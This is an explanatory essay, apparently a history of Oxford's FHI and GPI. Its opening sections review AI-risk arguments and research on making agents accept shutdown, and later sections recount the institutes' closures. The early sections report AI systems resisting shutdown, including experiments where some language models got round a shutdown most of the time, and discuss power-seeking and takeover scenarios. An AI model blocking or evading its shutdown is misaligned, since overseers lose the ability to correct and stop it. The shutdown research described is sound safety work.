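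Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking unless another action serves its goal better. People might also get in its way, or be made of material it could use. Bostrom worries that a machine could behave well for as long as cooperation serves its goal, and stop as soon as it expects to do better without us.

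Critics have disputed individual items on the list. Peter Salib, for example, doubts that an AI would want to improve itself, because it might not be able to control the goals of its improved successor. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that a machine isn't necessarily likely to pursue something just because it is useful for one of its goals, since it may have many. Staying switched on might help it prove theorems but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want. We can't predict what it will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight each one has. If carrying on would destroy humanity, any goal that involves human welfare counts heavily in favour of stopping.

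Others doubt that advanced AI needs goals. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 FHI report that people could and should build very capable systems without them. Joseph Carlsmith, who has written one of the most detailed versions of the argument about power-seeking, replies that goals are useful for carrying out complicated tasks, so designers may add them deliberately or they may emerge unintentionally during training.

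Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we assign rewards to the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the best one requires staying on. With 99 others, the chance is 99%. Staying on is better for most goals because it leaves more options open.

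GPI published one of the main critiques of these results, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The weak point is the random assignment of rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that learning what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't tell us much about how the agent will behave. Thorstad's later paper gives the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could steal it, kill it, or use it to frighten children, but having these options doesn't make them less likely to leave it alone, because they have already learned not to steal or be cruel. AI systems also carry over lessons from one situation to similar ones, though imperfectly.

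The theorems show that most possible goals would give a system reason to stay on, but the danger depends on which goals training produces. The premise seems plausible for systems that pursue only one objective, and much less certain for systems that also learn some respect for the people they work for.

### Could it prevail?

Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, partly because it might appear very quickly. In *Superintelligence* he treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

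rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human researchers. Eventually the system contributes most of it, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. From then on, every improvement also increases the effort available for the next one. If the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant R, the rate of improvement is proportional to I/R and intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If recalcitrance rises faster, progress slows down.

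Thorstad, who has argued at length against rapid self-improvement, thinks Bostrom gives too little reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low. Researchers in most fields make the easy discoveries first. Bales and colleagues don't find either side fully convincing, and raise a more basic problem with the claim that the ability to design better systems is proportional to intelligence. The claim only makes sense if we can say that one system is, for example, 1.5 times as intelligent as another, and perhaps we can only say that one is more intelligent. However, the argument only needs proportionality to hold for enough steps to get well past human ability, and each step could take years.

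Machines could also gain power without an intelligence explosion. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be a huge number of AI systems about as capable as people, and they might cooperate. Or people might hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. These possibilities make the third premise much easier to accept, because neither requires one machine to outwit the whole world.

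Companies and governments might release a system this dangerous because competition with one another encourages them to cut corners on safety. A system might also behave well during testing and become dangerous only afterwards, so its developers would have no warning.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI not aligned with human values would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. This was higher than his estimates for engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and for nuclear war and climate change (1 in 1,000 each), and it made up more than half of his estimate of total existential risk, 1 in 6.

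He began with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there was about a one in two chance of AI agents outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. To get from there to 1 in 10, the chance of catastrophe if such agents arrive has to be about one in five:

1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

The one in five reflects Ord's judgment of arguments like Bostrom's, and of how hard it would be to keep control of agents more capable than we are, rather than a survey or model. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports his warning that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude. He also thought that a sceptic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 was closer to him than it might appear. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 takes evidence eleven times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and people sometimes get evidence that strong from a single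 discovery. He thought either figure would make AI a global priority.

Ord revisited the subject in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He declined to give new risk estimates, saying that the old ones were heavily rounded and that none had changed much. But his picture of AI had changed a good deal. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games without learning anything about human values. Language models had since overtaken them. These weren't inherently agents, so the scenario he had taken from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer applied directly, and they had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the difficulty was now making them care about ethics rather than teaching them about it. He also thought that competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk and that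 governments' new interest had reduced it.

Some of this reassurance was short-lived, because companies have since turned language models into agents that use computers on their own, as Ord had expected to be possible. A 2023 survey that Bales and colleagues cite also gives a reason to raise Ord's estimate of one in ten. In it, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, far sooner than the end of Ord's hundred years. If such systems are almost certain to arrive this century, and the chance of catastrophe if they do is still one in five, the estimate should be closer to one in five than one in ten. Someone who keeps it at one in ten has to think the systems have become easier to control.

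### Will AI maximise expected utility?

GPI's philosophers mostly focused on steps in the argument that people tended to rush through, rather than on producing estimates. They tried to state these steps precisely enough to check. One is the common assumption that an advanced AI would act as if it were maximising expected utility, that is, as if it gave every outcome a score and chose the action with the highest expected score.

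The usual argument that a very capable AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser is that people could otherwise exploit it. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If it has an apple, a trader can offer it a cherry for the apple and a penny. The trader can then swap the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, charging a penny each time. The agent ends up with its original apple and three pence less, and the trader can start again. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be exploited this way, and the argument assumes that a very capable AI wouldn't let people exploit it.

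Bales (2023) set this argument out in detail in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a GPI working paper, and concluded that it fails because avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility are less tightly connected than the argument requires. He thinks the way it fails still helps show how we should model such systems.

Someone with incomplete preferences, for example, can avoid exploitation without having a score for every option. A person choosing between a job in Oxford and a job in Edinburgh may not prefer either, and often still won't if the Oxford job pays another £100 a year. If they valued the two jobs exactly equally, the extra money would make them prefer Oxford. A trader could try to exploit this person by getting them to swap the better-paid Oxford job for the Edinburgh job, and then the Edinburgh job for the original Oxford job. The person can prevent this by never accepting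 an option worse than one they have already turned down.

This matters for safety because an agent that scores every outcome also scores its own shutdown. Unless that score exactly equals its score for continuing to run, the agent has a reason to influence whether it is shut down.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley, then at GPI, made this worry exact in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wanted to know how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often fail. Thorstad lists six conditions for the first of Thornley's theorems, which in plain language are as follows:

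- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
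- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can also block the button, which lowers the chance to 10%, or press it, which raises the chance to 90%. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it reliably blocks the button, because that makes this outcome more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it reliably presses the button. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so Bales's criticism doesn't apply to it.

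The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. Armstrong had proposed a similar idea at FHI in 2010, called utility indifference, which adds a term to the agent's goal so that shutting down and carrying on always have the same expected value. Later work found that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, and so has no reason to keep its off switch working. Exact indifference is also fragile. If an agent's preferences are complete, so that it either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal, a small improvement to one of two equal options makes the agent prefer it. Thornley also proved that the more an agent cares about later rewards, the more it will give up to control the button.

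Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it describes the dangerous cases. In those cases, people would be asking the machine to stop. A machine that gives any weight to what people want will take an urgent request as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous, and may then prefer to shut down. He compares it to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The dog doesn't always do what its owner wants, he says, but it isn't a danger to him.

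Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, respond to an earlier form of this idea. A machine that treats a request to shut down as evidence about its goal must already have the goal of doing what its user wants, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Thorstad would say the machine only needs to care about people enough to stop short of catastrophe. That standard is much easier to meet, but an off switch is supposed to work when training has gone badly wrong, and relying on the machine's remaining good will would be risky then.

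Some evidence comes from real systems. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's figure to 2%. In a separate test, a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad takes these results mainly as a reason to give clear instructions. They do look more like overeagerness to finish a task than a desire to survive, but Bostrom was worried about exactly that kind of overeagerness.

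### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have incomplete preferences. They would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST will do its work as well as it can in the time it has, without favouring more time or less.

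"Preference" here is defined only by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. So in training, when an agent can simply choose how long to run, it should choose at random and then do the best job it can in that time.

An agent that picks at random whether to keep running may still be safe. Outside training, an agent hardly ever chooses an exact shutdown time. It chooses between actions that make an early or a late shutdown more likely, and resisting shutdown usually takes effort it could have spent on its task. In an example from the later experiments, an AI is writing a summary of a legal case, which will score 3 out of 10 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. If the AI spends some of its time on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, the summary will score only 1 if shutdown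 comes early and 7 if it comes late.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Chance of late shutdown | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 35% | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 75% | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. Thornley's proposed agent considers each shutdown time separately, sees that the script lowers its score in both cases, and doesn't write it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proves that POST and some further conditions imply this pattern of choice. One of the conditions is roughly that an agent with no preference between two prospects won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. For example, someone who is happy to decide by flipping a coin would be foolish to pay to bias it.

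The argument that such agents will accept shutdown also requires that resisting always uses some effort or resources. If an agent could resist without using any, it would have no preference either way and might resist by chance. The assumption is probably reasonable for anything as elaborate as the agent copying itself to another computer, but it is less obviously true when resisting takes a single line of code.

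### Training small agents

Rewarding random choice is awkward, because in any single attempt a random agent looks the same as one that always makes that choice. Thornley and colleagues got around this by grouping attempts and paying less for whichever length the agent had already chosen most often. In attempt number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a number below 1, which they set at 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths, and in ten attempts the agent has chosen the long one seven times and the short one three times. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9^2, or 0.81, and a short one by 0.9^−2, or about 1.23. The agent can't tell which attempt it is on, so it can't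 alternate between them. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can in both. They call this reward DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

The researchers tested DReST on very simple agents moving around a grid. In the main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown by another four. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 are on the grid, and the agent needs the extra time to reach the most valuable one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 runs.

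They measured each agent's usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given how long it chose to run. Neutrality is how evenly it chooses between lengths, on a scale that here goes from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (each length half the time). The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They also learned to collect coins about as fast as the ordinary agents, so they needed little extra training.

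In a real task, nobody would know the exact value of m, the best possible result for each length. So the researchers left out that correction and varied how much more valuable one coin was than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. That is a modest result, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time scores about 0.5.

### Larger networks and language models

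*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Thornley, used neural networks and tested them on new grids. With two standard training algorithms, agents trained with DReST scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored zero. Surprisingly, the DReST agents were also 11% and 17% more useful. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so DReST seems to have helped agents apply what they had learned to new ones.

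The team also trained language models, using written choices about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. The version from April 2026 reported near-perfect neutrality. In October, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* appeared in a revised form, after the researchers found that the order in which they listed the options had partly driven some of these results. They repeated the experiments with four larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. Neutrality came out as follows:

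| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

These scores come from eight answers to each question. Even a fair coin would average only about 0.90, because eight flips often don't split evenly, so the best of the four is close to choosing at random. All four still picked the better piece of work almost every time.

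The more important test used problems like the legal summary, where a model can give something up to influence its shutdown. The models had seen nothing like this in training. Compared with ordinary training, DReST reduced the share of answers that made this sacrifice by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain from it. The effect was in the predicted direction for all four models, which is encouraging, but Thornley's theory describes agents that never make such sacrifices. Answering a multiple-choice question about shutdown is also very different from being in a situation where a system could prevent it.

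Thorstad thinks the method would sacrifice too much usefulness even if it worked. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, a DReST agent chooses each half the time and averages about 50. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and say that agents that prefer longer runs are the ones likely to resist shutdown. In the legal example, leaving shutdown alone means giving up 0.4 points out of 10. Developers might accept that for a system that could do serious damage, but they would be less willing if they agreed with Thorstad that a clear request to stop will usually be enough.

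## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close?

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024 and has said little in public about why. Most of what outsiders know comes from former FHI staff. They say the faculty made their work steadily harder until it became impossible, although several also think FHI handled the faculty badly.

In a four-paragraph closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg's final report, which entered Oxford's research repository four days before the closure, gives more detail and concedes some mistakes. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff, and he clearly admired the institute. He also sought the other side's account, but the chair of the faculty chose not to comment, and the university answered his detailed questions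 with a short statement it had already issued.

So the two sides have not described the same events:

| Date | Event | Who has described it in public |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy offers up to £13.3 million | Oxford and FHI |
| 2020 | A freeze on hiring and fundraising begins | FHI |
| 2021 | FHI's largest team leaves the university | FHI |
| January 2023 | Bostrom's 1996 email becomes public and an inquiry begins | Oxford and FHI's director |
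| August 2023 | The inquiry ends | FHI's director, quoting Oxford |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts | FHI |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes | Oxford and FHI |

### A large grant and a hiring freeze

FHI had money it couldn't spend, whereas research institutes that depend on grants usually close when the money runs out. When the Oxford Martin School (2018) announced Open Philanthropy's second grant, it said that £6 million was a firm commitment and that the rest was mainly for recruiting staff. Up to £7.3 million therefore depended on hiring, which required the faculty's agreement. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant stayed unspent, at first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later because it stopped the hiring. He doesn't say how much was left.

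By 2019, many FHI staff saw trouble with the university's administration as a threat to the institute's existence. *the misfit prodigy*, a chapter from Ough's later book, describes an exercise that year in which staff listed such threats in a private shared document and voted on them. Some specifically named a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, which got ten votes, was that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents that nobody else read.

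Several former staff told Ough that relations had worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson, who chose not to comment, became chair of the faculty. The freeze followed in 2020. FHI's closing statement attributes it to the faculty, but Ough writes that the university imposed it late that year. Both could be right, since a faculty's new posts can also need approval from the Humanities Division. The faculty made occasional exceptions after negotiation. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. Neither Ough nor Sandberg reports what reason the faculty gave at the time, or what FHI would have had to do to end the freeze.

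A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because its contracts were short. If all 40 people at the institute's peak had been on three-year contracts, and FHI had extended them at its usual rate, it would have had only 12 people three years later unless it could hire replacements.

People also left before their contracts ended. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, became an independent organisation in 2021, according to Sandberg to escape the faculty's restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the two-year programme for young researchers, resigned in August of that year. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022. By then the institute had shrunk to the size it was when she arrived in 2017, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that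 year.

FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press its case for more autonomy with the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. He had heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material and wanted to disclose the email first. Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become a fierce critic of the movement, had found the email.

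Bostrom was 23 when he wrote it, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. His example was a sentence stating that black people are more stupid than white people, and he added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said he did not dislike black people or want anyone to treat them badly. But he wrote that most people would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he spelled out that hatred using a racial slur.

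In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the 1996 email, called the slur in it repulsive, and said he had also apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He said he had no expertise on whether genes also contribute to such differences between groups and would leave that debate to others. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense of the word but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement.

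Many readers thought the apology made things worse. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had reprinted the slur in full and had not explicitly apologised for what he had said about intelligence. He had declined to judge a scientific question outside his field, which is normally unobjectionable, but this question was very close to the one he had answered so crudely in 1996, and many people wanted him to say plainly that he had been wrong.

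Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. One man's words are weak evidence for that, since the main arguments for longtermism do not rely on any claim about race. But people sympathetic to FHI were also dismayed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit with offices in the same building, unequivocally condemned what Bostrom had written, and a former FHI staff member told Ough that the apology was insensitive.

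The faculty responded on 13 January with a statement that Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reproduced. The faculty board said the faculty believed in academic freedom and did not moderate its members' opinions, but that it rejected both Bostrom's views and his language. The chair sent the same text to every philosophy student. A black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its black students.

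The university condemned the views "in the strongest terms possible" and announced that it and the faculty were investigating. It also suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough, the university refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director.

The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023. The university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Bostrom later added an extract from the findings to the end of his apology. The public has seen only this extract, which he selected and which leaves out part of the text.

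### The last months

Within a few months of clearing Bostrom, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. It could let the contracts expire without having to show that anyone had done anything wrong.

To resolve FHI's difficulties, senior staff had considered keeping Bostrom as head of research and appointing a chief executive to run everything else. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's self-governing colleges or leaving the university altogether, but many of them were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Talks about moving to the physics department failed. Ough reports that FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging that plan, but he gives no evidence for it.

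Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps writing a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief, because he had expected the faculty to let FHI slowly dwindle to nothing.

The university issued two short statements. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. In the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Neither statement includes a reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him privately that it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth"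 to manage it. When he asked whether the email had played any part, the university said that it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

### Administrative conflict

Bostrom calls FHI's closure "death by bureaucracy", and nearly everyone from FHI who has spoken about it agrees. Sandberg gives the example of one small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account, or about 26 hours of work at five minutes an email. FHI's administrators jokingly called this amount of work an "Oxford". The funder and the university had approved the grant before this work began, so most of the delay seems to have come from the faculty. But Sandberg doesn't say what the emails were about, and some of them may have been FHI's fault.

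The system also had trouble with emergencies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of the virus, and a philanthropist offered money to extend it to the whole world. Part of the money was for hiring software engineers from outside the university, which made the grant so hard for Oxford to accept that the expansion never happened. In *the misfit prodigy*, Kulveit explains that he thinks universities process grants too slowly for a crisis. That would be true of many universities, even without any hostility toward the researchers involved.

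The two sides roughly agree that Oxford had limited capacity to support FHI. Sandberg says that the faculty had limited capacity to hire people for FHI, and the university apparently told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. A philosophy faculty mostly appoints people who stay for a long time, whereas FHI wanted to hire dozens of people quickly and replace most of them within three years. The faculty may have stopped hiring because it couldn't keep up, not because it wanted to destroy the institute.

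This explanation works better for 2020 than for 2024. FHI was much smaller by the end, so it should have been easier to manage. It may not have been, because its own administrators had left and the faculty had to lend it one. If so, the freeze helped create the shortage that the university later gave as its reason for closing the institute. It is also unclear why FHI couldn't use its money to hire more administrators. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as unrestricted, and hiring a few would have cost a small part of what went unspent. The faculty may have a good answer, but it hasn't given one publicly.

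### Different ideas of good work

Bostrom also complains of a "pressure to conform". Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued papers that appeared in prestigious journals and that other academics cited, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Bostrom said, more harshly, that the faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, hire a replacement to teach the same subject. An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of FHI.

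Sandberg recalls that in its early years FHI was under strong pressure to write things that other academics would recognise as research. Its small staff produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Open Philanthropy's money removed most of that pressure. It let the researchers work on what they thought mattered, but it also gave them less reason to write things that philosophers would read and admire. By then most of the researchers weren't philosophers. So the institute became harder for the faculty to manage at about the time it stopped producing much that the faculty wanted.

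Sandberg also writes that the university's insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. He gives no details, and the faculty would presumably say it was applying normal standards.

These differences probably explain why few philosophers fought to keep FHI. They don't explain why the faculty tolerated it for 15 years before the freeze. The faculty also doesn't seem to have objected to large questions about AI. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab inside the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. In *the misfit prodigy*, Ough guesses that the lab is a replacement for FHI with new staff and more classical philosophy. If he is right, the faculty objected to the way FHI worked.

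### FHI's own management

Some of the most damaging evidence about FHI comes from former staff who wanted it to succeed. Sandberg writes that the institute put too little effort into university politics and made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He also thinks it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long after it had grown large.

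Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run FHI in its earlier years, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Some of the offences were very small. The university told staff off for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough reports that FHI bought a visitor a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly charges. None of this is a reason to close an institute, but such incidents probably made administrators less willing to hurry FHI's later requests.

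Bostrom wanted to shield his researchers, and most of all himself, from distractions. Singh worked at FHI for five years, partly as his executive assistant, and knocked on his office door only seven or eight times. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Cotton-Barratt sent him a resignation letter and shared it with colleagues and some of FHI's allies. In it, he praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter on to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it set FHI back by about a year in its dealings with the administration. The freeze was already in force, so the letter can't have caused it, but the habits Cotton-Barratt described may have contributed.

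Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI who is now a critic of it, told Ough that Bostrom was an autocratic leader who ignored signs of trouble. She said his stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with political problems. In a remark that Sandberg quotes, Bostrom gives most of the credit for FHI's survival to its own administrators, some of whom worked extraordinary hours, and compares typical university administrators unfavourably with them. FHI depended on the goodwill of the university's administrators, and his opinion of them would not have helped if they knew about it.

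The criticisms make it more likely that, with a better manager, FHI could have avoided the freeze or negotiated an end to it, especially if someone other than Bostrom had been in charge of talking to the faculty. GPI is the natural comparison, because it worked on related subjects and was getting along with the Faculty of Philosophy when FHI closed. But Ough describes GPI as less zany and easier for academics to understand, so its good relations may have had as much to do with its research as with its managers. GPI also closed the following year.

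### Reputation

Newspapers often mentioned the email when they reported FHI's closure. Cherwell also mentioned Torres's description of FHI's ideology as "eugenics on steroids" and the arrest for fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent supporter of effective altruism. FHI staff had travelled to the Bahamas in the summer of 2022, when he was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects. His company collapsed later that year. It would be natural for a university to want to distance itself from all this.

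The email can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email resurfaced. The timing also rules out Bankman-Fried's fraud as a cause. FHI had already lost its largest team and much of its staff by then. The email could still have influenced the decision not to renew the contracts. The university's denial is only modest evidence against this, because it reached the public through Bostrom, and a university that had just cleared a professor of racism would hardly want to admit to closing his institute over the same email. But no known document or witness connects the email to the decision.

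The email made a rescue harder. FHI lost its director for months when it needed someone to negotiate for it, and any college or department thinking of taking it in now had to consider the publicity as well as the paperwork. Sandberg's chapter on the final years mentions neither the email nor the suspension, and neither does the closing statement. FHI's own record therefore probably overstates how far the faculty alone caused the closure.

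At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Ord said that FHI's closure had been overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right for the end of 2023, when the institute had few staff, could not freely hire or raise money, and had a director who had only recently returned from suspension. It is less obviously true of 2020, when FHI had a large grant, a new book by Ord was attracting attention from governments, and the pandemic made the institute's work on biological risks look prescient. If the faculty had lifted its freeze on hiring and fundraising after a few months, FHI might well have recovered. The faculty's reasons for keeping the freeze would therefore explain more about the closure than anything that happened afterwards.

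## Why did the Global Priorities Institute close?

Nobody has publicly explained why the Global Priorities Institute closed. The institute states on its website that it closed at the end of July 2025 and that a community of interested researchers will carry on many parts of its work, but it gives no reason. The University of Oxford doesn't appear to have made a statement, and no dated announcement of the closure has turned up.

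GPI seems to have given its followers little warning. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, has an entry titled *Global Priorities Institute* that collects posts about the institute. The latest post there from GPI's own account, from January 2025, presents a philosophy paper. The entry's last edit, on 22 May 2025, ten weeks before the closure, left it describing GPI as open, with Vivalt as its director. She had resigned months earlier, so the entry was already out of date, but an editor who knew that the institute was about to close would probably have mentioned it.

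### GPI's last years

Open Philanthropy gave GPI £2 million to get started, and two private donors promised another £2 million. The institute was still growing a few years later. According to *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, four postdoctoral researchers joined in autumn 2020 and three more between August 2021 and January 2022. GPI was also planning a book for Oxford University Press, presumably *Essays on Longtermism*, and had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from authors outside the institute.

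Greaves stepped down as director in 2022, and Vivalt arrived early the next year. Vivalt, an economist, had combined the results of many studies of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to try to find out which aid programmes work best. The results varied so much that she couldn't draw firm conclusions, and she reasoned that effects must be even harder to predict in fields with less evidence. She therefore kept decision-making under uncertainty as a priority in her plans for GPI. She also wanted more economics based on data, since GPI's economists had mostly worked on theory, and she hoped to expand into psychology. She was more tentative about AI, and wrote that GPI was looking into whether it had anything useful to contribute.

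It soon decided that it did. GPI's final publication list has about 100 works of philosophy by its staff, affiliates and outside contributors. Twenty-eight date from before 2023, and GPI files none of them under AI risk or digital minds. Of the 73 newer or forthcoming works, 22 (30%) are on those subjects. The change was a little less sudden than it looks from these figures, because philosophy papers often circulate for years before a journal publishes them. One of the 22, on whether we live in a computer simulation, was already available in 2021.

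GPI's psychology research also shifted towards AI. Eight of the 19 psychology papers on the list are about AI, and most of these concern digital minds. GPI's researchers and their collaborators surveyed experts on how digital minds might develop, and asked AI researchers and the public whether AI systems could have subjective experiences. The philosopher Bradford Saad worked with the psychologist Lucius Caviola on scenarios for a rapid increase in the number of digital minds. GPI's staff also tried to influence policy. Saad wrote *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, a response to a United Nations proposal, with help from Mogensen, GPI's assistant director for philosophy, and comments from many of their colleagues.

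In November 2024, eight months before it closed, GPI published new research agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) has "Version 1" on its cover. Vivalt said work on the agendas began when she arrived almost two years earlier, and included working groups to judge whether a topic was promising.

### Money, directors and strategy

GPI depended on grants, so a lack of money is an obvious possible explanation for its closure. After the agendas appeared, a reader asked Vivalt how GPI could broaden its research when its budget seemed to be shrinking. Open Philanthropy had listed grants to GPI of around $3 million about every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but none in the year since. GPI had also skipped its summer fellowship for doctoral students in 2024, and the reader had the impression that it had stopped hiring postdocs.

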